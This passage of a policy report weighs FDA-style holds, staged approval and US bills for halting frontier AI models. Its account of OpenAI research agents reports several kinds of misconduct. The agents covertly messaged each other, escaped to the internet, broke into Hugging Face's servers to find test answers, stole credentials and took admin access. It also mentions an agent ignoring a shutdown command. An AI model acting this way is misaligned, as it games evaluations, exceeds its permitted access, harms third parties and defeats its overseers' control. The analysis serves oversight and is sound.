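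Most holds therefore end, often within months. A delay of that length matters more to an AI developer than to a drug company, because a drug takes years to develop, while a rival AI developer may release a better model during the hold.

### When the application is untrue

The eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* lets the FDA terminate an application that "contains an untrue statement of a material fact" or omits required material information. The company normally gets 30 days to explain or correct the problem, and can ask for a hearing if the FDA rejects its answer. After a drug reaches the market, federal law also allows the FDA to withdraw approval because the application contained an untrue statement of material fact.

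The FDA can use either power without proving that anyone intended to deceive it. This makes sense because the agency is deciding whether it can rely on the evidence, and an honest error can make evidence as unreliable as a lie can. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty for a false model report would apply only to false reports made knowingly.

Since 1991 the FDA has also had an application integrity policy, which it adopted after some makers of generic drugs bribed its reviewers and submitted false data. If a company's wrongdoing raises a significant question about the reliability of its data, the agency stops reviewing the affected applications until the company has audited them, usually with outside help, and corrected the causes. In February 2009 the FDA applied the policy to drugs from a plant in India owned by the generics company Ranbaxy. In 2013, four years after the FDA stopped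 relying on the plant's data, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies and agreed to pay $500 million.

The FDA does not always withdraw a product after finding problems with the data in its application. In 2019 it learned that AveXis, a Novartis subsidiary, had manipulated some animal data in its application for the gene therapy Zolgensma. AveXis had known of the problem before the approval but did not tell the agency until a month after it. The FDA left the drug on the market because the results from human trials still supported it.

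An AI regulator could copy the integrity policy fairly easily. If it found that a developer had misreported one evaluation, it could refuse to rely on the developer's other evaluations until an outside body had repeated them. This would work only where the developer needed the regulator to accept its evidence before proceeding, and would have no practical effect if developers only had to publish their reports.

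### Permission in stages

Nuclear regulators go further than the FDA does with trials, because some stages of work cannot begin without the regulator's consent, however long the operator waits. In Britain, an operator divides the construction and commissioning of a reactor into stages, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can specify which ones need its written consent. Before each of these stages, the operator must submit a safety case that satisfies inspectors. The regulator licensed the Hinkley Point C site in 2012 but did not consent to the main concrete for the first reactor until late 2018, although arguments over financing caused much of the gap. Operators also need consent to restart a reactor after each major maintenance shutdown.

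A similar scheme for AI might require separate permission for a large training run, internal use, release to selected customers and general release. The regulator could ask for a little evidence at the start and much more later. But a reactor cannot produce power before it has fuel, while a developer can use an unfinished model at any point during training. The regulator would have to define the stages by what the developer does with the model and then check that its staff had not started a stage without permission.

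### What the European Commission can require

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission equivalent powers. The Commission may request that a provider of general-purpose models comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined under Article 101.

The Commission's power over inadequate evidence is narrower than the FDA's. Article 93 lets it require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which include the duty to keep full technical documentation. It could therefore make a provider fill gaps in its account of the tests it had run. But the duty to assess systemic risks, and so to run an important missing test, is in Article 55, which that part of Article 93 does not mention. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after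 its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so on this route the burden of proof stays largely with the regulator.

The power to restrict or withdraw a model is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that this allows it to restrict a model whose provider has not shown it to be safe. A provider would reply that withdrawal is disproportionate when nobody has found a danger. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction and withdrawal as the most extreme measures, for use when the Commission identifies non-compliance or serious systemic risk. Ordering a model's withdrawal solely because a test is missing would require a bold reading of the law.

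Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The FDA also talks first, but an AI provider doesn't have to wait 30 days before release, so the model may be in use throughout the dialogue. Article 93 also doesn't provide a clear way to stop internal use, since it refers to restricting a model's availability on the market.

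### American bills and the ban that New York dropped

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. Those who failed to do so would be barred from releasing the model and fined at least $1 million a day.

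Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's testing as compulsory before release, but a model would not have to pass. The department would give the developer a report on the risks but would not decide whether release was safe, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible test results. The bill doesn't make clear whether a developer must wait for testing to finish. The department could perhaps delay a release by asking for more material, and it would face no deadline.

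Developers would have to supply evidence but would not have to persuade anyone with it. This would still help officials learn what adequate evidence looks like, which seems to be the purpose. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing rules, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban covers only release outside the company, so internal use could continue. By June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

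New York came closer to banning unsafe releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. Even under the original version, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. A missing test would have been evidence of carelessness, but not sufficient grounds for a halt.

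The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would also allow halts only for imminent catastrophic risk, not for an inadequate submission. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would move the burden fully to developers by requiring a licence.

### Prior approval for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024), an academic proposal, works out what prior approval would involve, starting with the history of drug law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The company had tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Congress did not require the agency's positive approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

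The proposal would apply to any model that a company planned to train using computing power above a high threshold. Before training, the company would describe the model, its timetable and the abilities it expected, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures before authorising the run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it and which safeguards the company had to maintain.

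This sequence follows the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying aircraft. *Certified Safe* supports the choice with the safety record of American commercial aviation, which it says had two deaths between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025, after the proposal appeared, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The figure also leaves out the two crashes abroad of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. An approval system can fail if the company misinforms the regulator, so it needs the penalties for false statements as much as a disclosure system does.

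The proposal lists unauthorised internal use as a major problem for enforcement, and acknowledges that the regulator would need a complete list of safety requirements and reliable experiments for each. It also expresses doubt that a computing threshold can separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

### An incomplete biological-risk assessment

Suppose a developer files a safety report 30 days before it plans to release a model. The biology section tests only written questions, although the model can also interpret photographs and might help a beginner troubleshoot a failed experiment. The developer ran out of time to test these abilities and discloses this in the report. The developer has not lied, but nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

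Under a disclosure law, a developer can release a model even if its submission leaves out a test. An outside expert might notice the gap, and the regulator might ask about it, but the developer can reply that it will run the test next quarter. It has broken a rule only if the law or its own framework required the test. If it also publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Under a hold power modelled on the FDA's, an official calls the developer on day 20 and asks for the missing test. The developer cannot finish it in time, so the regulator imposes a partial hold on day 28. The developer can still sell the model with its image functions switched off, provided it shows that users cannot easily restore them. The test takes five weeks, the developer responds on day 63, and the regulator must answer by day 93. The hold delays only the image functions, by about nine weeks.

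Under prior approval, the regulator and the developer would have agreed on a list of tests during training. If the list had included photographs, the developer would have known months earlier that it had to run that test, which might then have caused no delay. If nobody had thought to include them, the regulator might have approved the model with the same gap in its testing.

| | Disclosure only | Power to hold | Prior approval |
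|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release date | Full release | Release without image functions | No release until the regulator accepts the evidence |
| If the regulator does nothing | Model is released | Model is released, unless a hold has already begun | Model stays unreleased |
| If the test later shows serious danger | Regulator needs another power to act | Restriction stays in place | Approval refused, or granted with stronger safeguards |

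The power to hold depends on an alert regulator. If the official had not read the biology section within 30 days, the result would have been the same as under disclosure. Prior approval protects the public even when the regulator is slow, but the developer then has to wait.

### Delay, thin expertise and immature tests

Developers can fairly object that a hold of 74 days, the median for toxicity holds on cancer drugs, might use up most of their lead over a rival. The hold would also delay good uses, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delayed benefit.

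In guidance from 2000, the FDA said that it resolves most potential clinical holds through discussion, before it has to issue them. Inside Health Policy reports that a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 reduced holds on gene therapies, although the claim comes from a study by current and former FDA officials. An AI developer could similarly agree its tests with the regulator during training. A partial hold could also let security researchers use a model before the public did.

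Excessive demands are harder to prevent. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, recommends clarifying which data an application requires and which data companies only presume it requires. It also recommends better communication about holds and a simpler notification route for Phase 1 trials. If drug companies still have to guess what the FDA requires after decades of practice, AI developers would probably guess more and file reports padded with unnecessary tests.

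A more serious objection is that AI regulators have little expertise. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 applications in 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, and reviews them with specialists in established fields. No AI regulator has comparable experience. But an AI regulator would have far fewer models to review, and noticing that a report omits photographs takes less skill than proving that the model can help someone make a weapon. Inexperienced officials can still misjudge whether evidence is sufficient, so a senior official should sign each hold and give specific reasons, as at the FDA.

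The most serious problem is that AI safety tests are immature. The FDA can say what a toxicology study should contain, but researchers have not agreed which tests would show that a highly capable model is safe, and an unsafe model may pass a test if it recognises that it is being tested. A regulator might therefore demand proof of safety that no company could supply, in which case a hold would become a permanent ban that no legislature had voted for.

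A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring particular evidence, such as results from a version of the model without refusal training, because a developer can supply it even if the science is unsettled. Each hold should state what evidence would end it. If the regulator cannot name any, its concern is that nobody yet knows how to make the model safe, and it should have to defend a ban openly on that ground.

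## Emergency orders to stop a dangerous model

A regulator needs the power to issue emergency orders, which suspend or restrict a model when serious harm may be imminent. If it has strong evidence that a model is dangerous, it has no reason to wait for another test. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the clearest example of why these orders must cover testing and internal use as well as release.

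### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that led the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

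By 8 July the agents were online again. They were stuck on a difficult test of hacking skills and began to look for the answers on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials and some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The company began stopping the test runs that day and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

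OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings and the late alert therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, though it is credible because it reflects badly on the company.

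After this escape, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Section 8(a) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not define development or internal use, but a test inside the company is surely one or the other.

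The list of activities in Section 8(a) omits storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from how a developer stores a model. This omission matters if thieves are about to steal the weights. The Secretary could ban use of the model until the developer secured the weights, but only by finding that the use itself was dangerous.

Under section 8(b), the finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for judging this kind of risk, it must also apply them to the case and attach the results. Section 8 does not require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a post named in the bill, but can overrule that official. Requiring the finding to record the Under Secretary's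 opinion would make it harder for a Secretary to ignore expert advice quietly. In an emergency, a provisional order can come before the full finding.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the required scale. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm can be further off. A model that could help someone release a pathogen next year arguably presents that risk today. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree. Congress should say which reading it intends, because requiring the harm itself to be imminent could prevent the Secretary from acting until a few days before a disaster.

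An order can cover all or part of a developer's work on a model. The Secretary could block particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow an activity only while specified safeguards are in place. In OpenAI's case, an order might have prohibited hacking tests unless the production monitoring was on, while letting researchers use the same model for mathematics. A partial order would burden the developer far less than a full suspension, so officials should be more willing to issue one when the evidence is incomplete.

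Section 8(c) lists what an order must contain:

- the developer and the models it covers
- the acts or circumstances that create the risk, in reasonable detail
- the preliminary basis for a provisional order, or the full written finding for a final one
- the restrictions and a timetable for complying with them
- the criteria for lifting the order
- any corrective action that could remove the danger

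The last item would help a developer that can fix the problem, but the Secretary does not have to identify a fix before issuing an order. This is reasonable in an emergency, when officials may know that a model is attacking other computers without knowing why.

### Who and what an order covers

An order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer. Under section 8(d), it binds the developer's affiliates and any company that takes over its business or rights, so a developer cannot avoid the order by moving the model to a subsidiary. The order also binds anyone else who knows about it and acts together with the developer in the forbidden work. This would probably include a cloud company that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order.

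Under the bill, an emergency order also applies to versions of the model made by changing its weights, unless the order says otherwise. These changes include fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), compression and merging with another model. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by making a small adjustment and renaming the model.

The order also covers derived models, which learn in substantial part from the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can inherit dangerous abilities even though its weights are new. The order automatically covers only derived models developed after it, so the Secretary would have to name any existing ones separately.

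The rule on derived models could be too broad. If a developer uses a halted model to write much of the training material for its next one, the order could halt the new model too, even if the danger came from a feature that the new model lacks. The Secretary can exclude such models when writing the order. The department would need a good understanding of the developer's training methods to draw that line, and it may not have one on the first day of an emergency.

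### The price of defiance

A person or company bound by an order would owe up to $10 million for each violation, and each day would count as a new violation. This is ten times the bill's daily maximum for a false model report. The penalty alone might still not be enough to make a large developer comply. The hypothetical developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day. If the model it was ordered to halt earned $30 million a day in profit, the developer could keep running it, pay the maximum penalty for one violation a day, and keep $20 million of that daily profit.

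The other sanctions in section 8(m) make that plan unattractive. If the US attorney general shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction or similar order, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company that continued would then be defying a judge as well as the department. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million each in addition to the possible 10-year prison sentence. The offence covers anyone who wilfully directs or induces a violation, so an executive who told engineers to keep a model running could go to prison.

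These penalties work best when the model runs as a public service, because customers would notice if it were still running. A secret internal run is much harder to detect, and section 8 gives the department no power to inspect the developer's computers to check compliance.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to write rules within 90 days. The rules would make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

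The department could order a company to use these controls only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", not merely that one might. Some covered incidents need not have hurt anyone. They include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill would therefore let the government act earlier than the FRONTIER Act would in some cases and later in others. For example, it could act earlier after a harmless attempt to resist shutdown, but later if there were a strong warning and no incident had yet occurred.

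After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review, which is a clear improvement on the FRONTIER Act. The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for breaking the Act's emergency provisions and $2 million a day for breaking its other rules, with no prison sentence for either. The department would assess the penalties itself after a hearing, so companies would probably raise the jury-trial objection that succeeded in *Jarkesy*.

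Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, has a trigger much closer to the FRONTIER Act's. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it requires a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The AEGIS Act was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

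| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk | Incident that has occurred | Foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 10 deaths or $100 million; no minimum for loss of control, concealment or resisting shutdown | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
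| Kinds of danger | Several types of weapon, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, evading control | Unintended conduct of any kind, loss of control, concealment, resisting shutdown | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control |
| Models under internal test | Covered | Largely excluded | Apparently covered |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

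### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Anthropic's threshold mirrors California law, including SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act's definition is also very close to SB 53's. In SB 53, however, the figures determine which dangers a developer must plan for and report, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. A high threshold there spares companies from writing about every minor fault. In the two federal texts, the same figures limit when the government can protect people.

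California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have prohibited the use of models only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the AEGIS draft for its narrow conditions and for letting developers pay their evaluators. Both federal texts apply to future harm, so nobody has to die before a model can be halted, though the headline could give that impression. Business Today and Baker Botts both observe that no recent AI incident has caused harm on this scale, but that does not settle much when the test is future harm, because an incident that did little damage can still be evidence that the next one will do a lot.

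A stronger version of the criticism is that convincing evidence of a catastrophe tends to arrive late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers about three days after regaining internet access. Officials who wait until they can justify a forecast of $1 billion in damage may have only hours left to act, or no time at all.

The threshold also excludes some serious harm. The Secretary could not use section 8 to stop a model that was certain to kill 40 people. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks would not qualify either, despite losses of $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to property, including intangible property, but not a fall in share value.

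The main argument for a high threshold is that a power to halt models is easy to abuse. An administration could use it to punish a company that criticised the president, or to help a rival. EFF, a digital rights group, accuses the Trump administration of repeatedly singling out Anthropic for "arbitrary, heavy-handed rules and sanctions". The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let officials use its models for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance, and a court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. EFF was not arguing for a casualty threshold, but a developer would want one to guard against this kind of treatment.

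The threshold only partly protects against orders issued from a bad motive, because it applies to a forecast, and a determined Secretary can usually find some chain of events that ends in $1 billion of damage. The written reasons, the duty to describe the dangerous conduct and the possibility of outside review do more to expose such a motive. A high threshold makes most sense for a full suspension, which can destroy a business. For a narrow restriction, such as requiring monitoring during hacking tests, Congress could set a much lower threshold and still require the same written reasons.

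### Would the break-in have qualified?

The harm the agents actually did was far below the threshold. Nobody died, and Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed. But the test under the FRONTIER Act is whether there was a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale.

The conduct was certainly of the right kind, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded OpenAI's control. The scale of the risk is debatable. The agents had high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers and held credentials for databases and code. Developers around the world download models from the platform, so tampering there could have spread widely. But OpenAI says the agents were fixated on finding answers to a test, and there is no public evidence that they tried to destroy anything.

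The Secretary could probably have justified an order on 19 July, when agents were still active in OpenAI's network and the extent of the breach was unknown. It would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI was already stopping the runs. An order could still have been useful afterwards, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it voluntarily, and could reverse those steps. An order would have made them binding until the company met stated conditions.

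Intervention would have helped most between late May, when one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and 8 July, when the agents regained access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. If the company had treated the behaviour in May as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours, about six weeks before the break-in. Officials would then have known about a containment problem, but they would have struggled to call it an imminent catastrophe when their only evidence was agents leaving notes and making unauthorised connections. A power to make OpenAI fix its test environment before resuming would have been more useful than section 8 and would not have required a forecast of mass casualties.

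The Kill Switch bill has no damage requirement for loss of control, so the break-in would easily meet that part of its criteria. The exclusion for testing is the obstacle, as it is for the bill's reporting duty. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", an undefined term that describes OpenAI's evaluation rather well. The sponsors could fix this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. They would also need to cover models that a company does not offer to customers.

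### What an order can physically stop

Most people use frontier models through the developer's own service, with the weights on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can end access quickly. When the government issued its order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company withdrew both from all users within hours, according to Lawfare. Stopping a model suddenly can be dangerous if a hospital or power company relies on it. The Kill Switch bill would have officials consider this risk, along with ways to move users to a backup or an earlier version.

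A developer can also stop internal runs, as OpenAI did. The government would mostly have to trust the company to do so, since no customer would notice if the runs continued. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) similarly notes that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on private companies to cooperate. The controls also have to work, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a shutdown command and kept running until someone stopped it manually.

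Even a successful shutdown may leave damage elsewhere. OpenAI could cut off the model that the agents depended on, but it could not repair other companies' systems or cancel every credential that the agents had copied. An order to one developer therefore needs to come with warnings to other affected organisations, which section 8(c) does not require. The Kill Switch bill requires notice to the system's users and operators, but Hugging Face, as the victim of this attack, was neither a user nor an operator.

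An order is harder to enforce against copies held by others. A developer may have given the weights to a cloud partner or an outside laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would bind a partner that knew about it and kept working with the developer on the forbidden activity. It is much less clear whether the order would bind a customer who runs a copy independently. The developer could ask for the copy back and might have a contractual right to demand it. A thief or a foreign intelligence service would ignore the order.

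An order can do very little about published weights, because anyone can download them, copy them and run them on private computers without contacting the developer. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 reassured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The rules on modified and derived models extend an order to more models, but only the developer and those working with it must obey, so the order does not bind a stranger who fine-tunes a published copy.

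An order to halt a model can fully work only before its weights are published. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights would count as a substantial modification, and require a new model report, if it made a new risk assessment necessary. But the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day. A short compulsory delay between the two would give officials a chance to issue an order before the weights are released.

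### Whether a shutdown mechanism is a weakness

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the kill switch the bill requires is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will eventually find. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the device a year later. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. It argues that losing the service would still be dangerous as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents. It also argues that foreign governments will avoid American models that Washington can turn off.

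Under the bill, the government would send an order to the company, and the company's own staff would carry it out. The bill does not give CISA a key, a password or a remote connection to the controls. Hosted services already need ways to block abusive accounts and take faulty models offline, so for them the bill would mostly make an existing ability compulsory.

An attacker who took over the company's shutdown controls could still shut down a service that thousands of organisations use, and rules that require fast, central shutdown could make such an attack more damaging. CISA could reduce the risk by requiring the company to keep the controls separate from the networks where agents run, test the controls regularly, and have two senior employees approve any full shutdown. Separation is especially important because OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure.

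The comparison with the Clipper Chip would be much stronger if Congress tried to control copies that the developer does not hold. A mechanism for disabling downloaded models would have to accept remote commands on other people's computers, and anyone who learned to forge those commands could disable the models too. The Kill Switch bill does not clearly require such a mechanism, since it applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or a similar mechanism. CISA's rules should state that the bill does not require one, even though this means a halt order could not stop published models.

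## Hearings, time limits and court review of a halt

Officials who consider halting a model can err by stopping a safe model or by letting a dangerous one run. A wrongful halt harms the developer, its staff and its customers, while letting a dangerous model run mostly harms people who take no part in the proceedings and may never have heard of the model. Hearings and court review make wrongful halts less common, but if they come before the order takes effect, they leave dangerous models running for longer.

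The speed of review also affects how much evidence officials should need. Suppose a model earns its developer $30 million a day in profit and, if it is dangerous, will do $10 billion of damage unless officials stop it. Halting a safe model for 45 days would cost the developer $1.35 billion. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a halt is worthwhile when

p × $10 billion > (1 − p) × $1.35 billion

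which means when p is above about 12%. If a quick review would release a safe model after 10 days, the wrongful halt would cost $300 million and the break-even chance would fall to about 3%. The calculation leaves out customers' losses and treats all harm as money, so nobody should decide a real case with it. But the faster the review, the weaker the evidence on which officials can reasonably act.

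### The FRONTIER Act's clock

Under section 8(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary would start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary could act at once, but would have to explain why in writing and then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

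Once the government serves the order and it takes effect, the developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days from receiving the application to hold the hearing and rule. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate.

A provisional order expires 45 days after service, seven days after the Secretary's ruling, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only the 45-day limit, but the seven-day limit would apply first if the Secretary ruled quickly. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must also rule on it before issuing the final order.

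| | Developer applies on day 2 and the Secretary rules in 10 days | Developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes all 30 days | Developer does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Day 12 | Day 40 | None |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 19 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Secretary can issue a final order | Days 12 to 19 | Days 40 to 45 | After day 10, until day 45 |
| Latest end of the final order, if not renewed | Day 109 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

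A developer that waits until day 10 to apply may therefore leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final order, which must include full written findings. It would be sensible to draft the findings during the hearing. If the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses, no final order can follow, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. This gives the government a strong reason to rule on time, but it could also end the halt on a dangerous model because an official was slow. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge briefly extend a provisional order when the department shows good cause.

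A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer does not get a new hearing before a renewal. It can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

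These deadlines come from the July text, and the revision that Lau and colleagues describe could change them.

### Up to 45 days without a court

Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review, suspend or limit the provisional one, except on certain constitutional claims. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the halt continues in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

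The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. The judge would check whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision rationally, but would not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide independently what the law means, so the court, not the Commerce Department, would decide what "imminent" means.

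If the provisional order lapses without a final order, the developer may never get a court to review the halt on ordinary grounds. A Secretary could halt a model just before its launch, keep it halted for 45 days and let the order expire. The developer in the example would have lost $1.35 billion, and section 8 offers no compensation. The public might not find out, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days, which is the main safeguard during this period.

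Under this arrangement, a Secretary with poor evidence has a reason to avoid issuing a final order, because the developer could then go to court. Provisional orders based on poor evidence most need review, but they are also the most likely to escape it. Congress could fix this by letting developers sue over any provisional order after a week or two, even if the order has already lapsed.

The narrow constitutional exception in section 8(k)(7) covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a developer's claim that the Secretary halted its model because the developer criticised the president, since that claim challenges a single order. A judge might hear the claim anyway. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims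 out of court, because a law that did so would raise serious constitutional doubts.

Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk shows why early access to a judge matters. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, lists the company's claims, which include arbitrary decision-making and violations of free speech and due process. Raul is not neutral, because he signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the company won a preliminary injunction. A developer with similar complaints about a provisional order under section 8 would probably have to wait for a final order before a judge could consider most of them.

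An executive who wilfully defied a provisional order could face up to 10 years in prison, even though no court had been allowed to check whether the order was lawful. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that people prosecuted for returning after deportation could challenge the deportation order if the original proceedings had denied them court review. The executive's lawyers would argue that he or she should likewise be able to challenge the provisional order.

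### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, Business Today reports, Commerce officials could not shut down a model themselves, even after determining that it posed an imminent risk. They would have to ask a judge of the same Washington district court to suspend it. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

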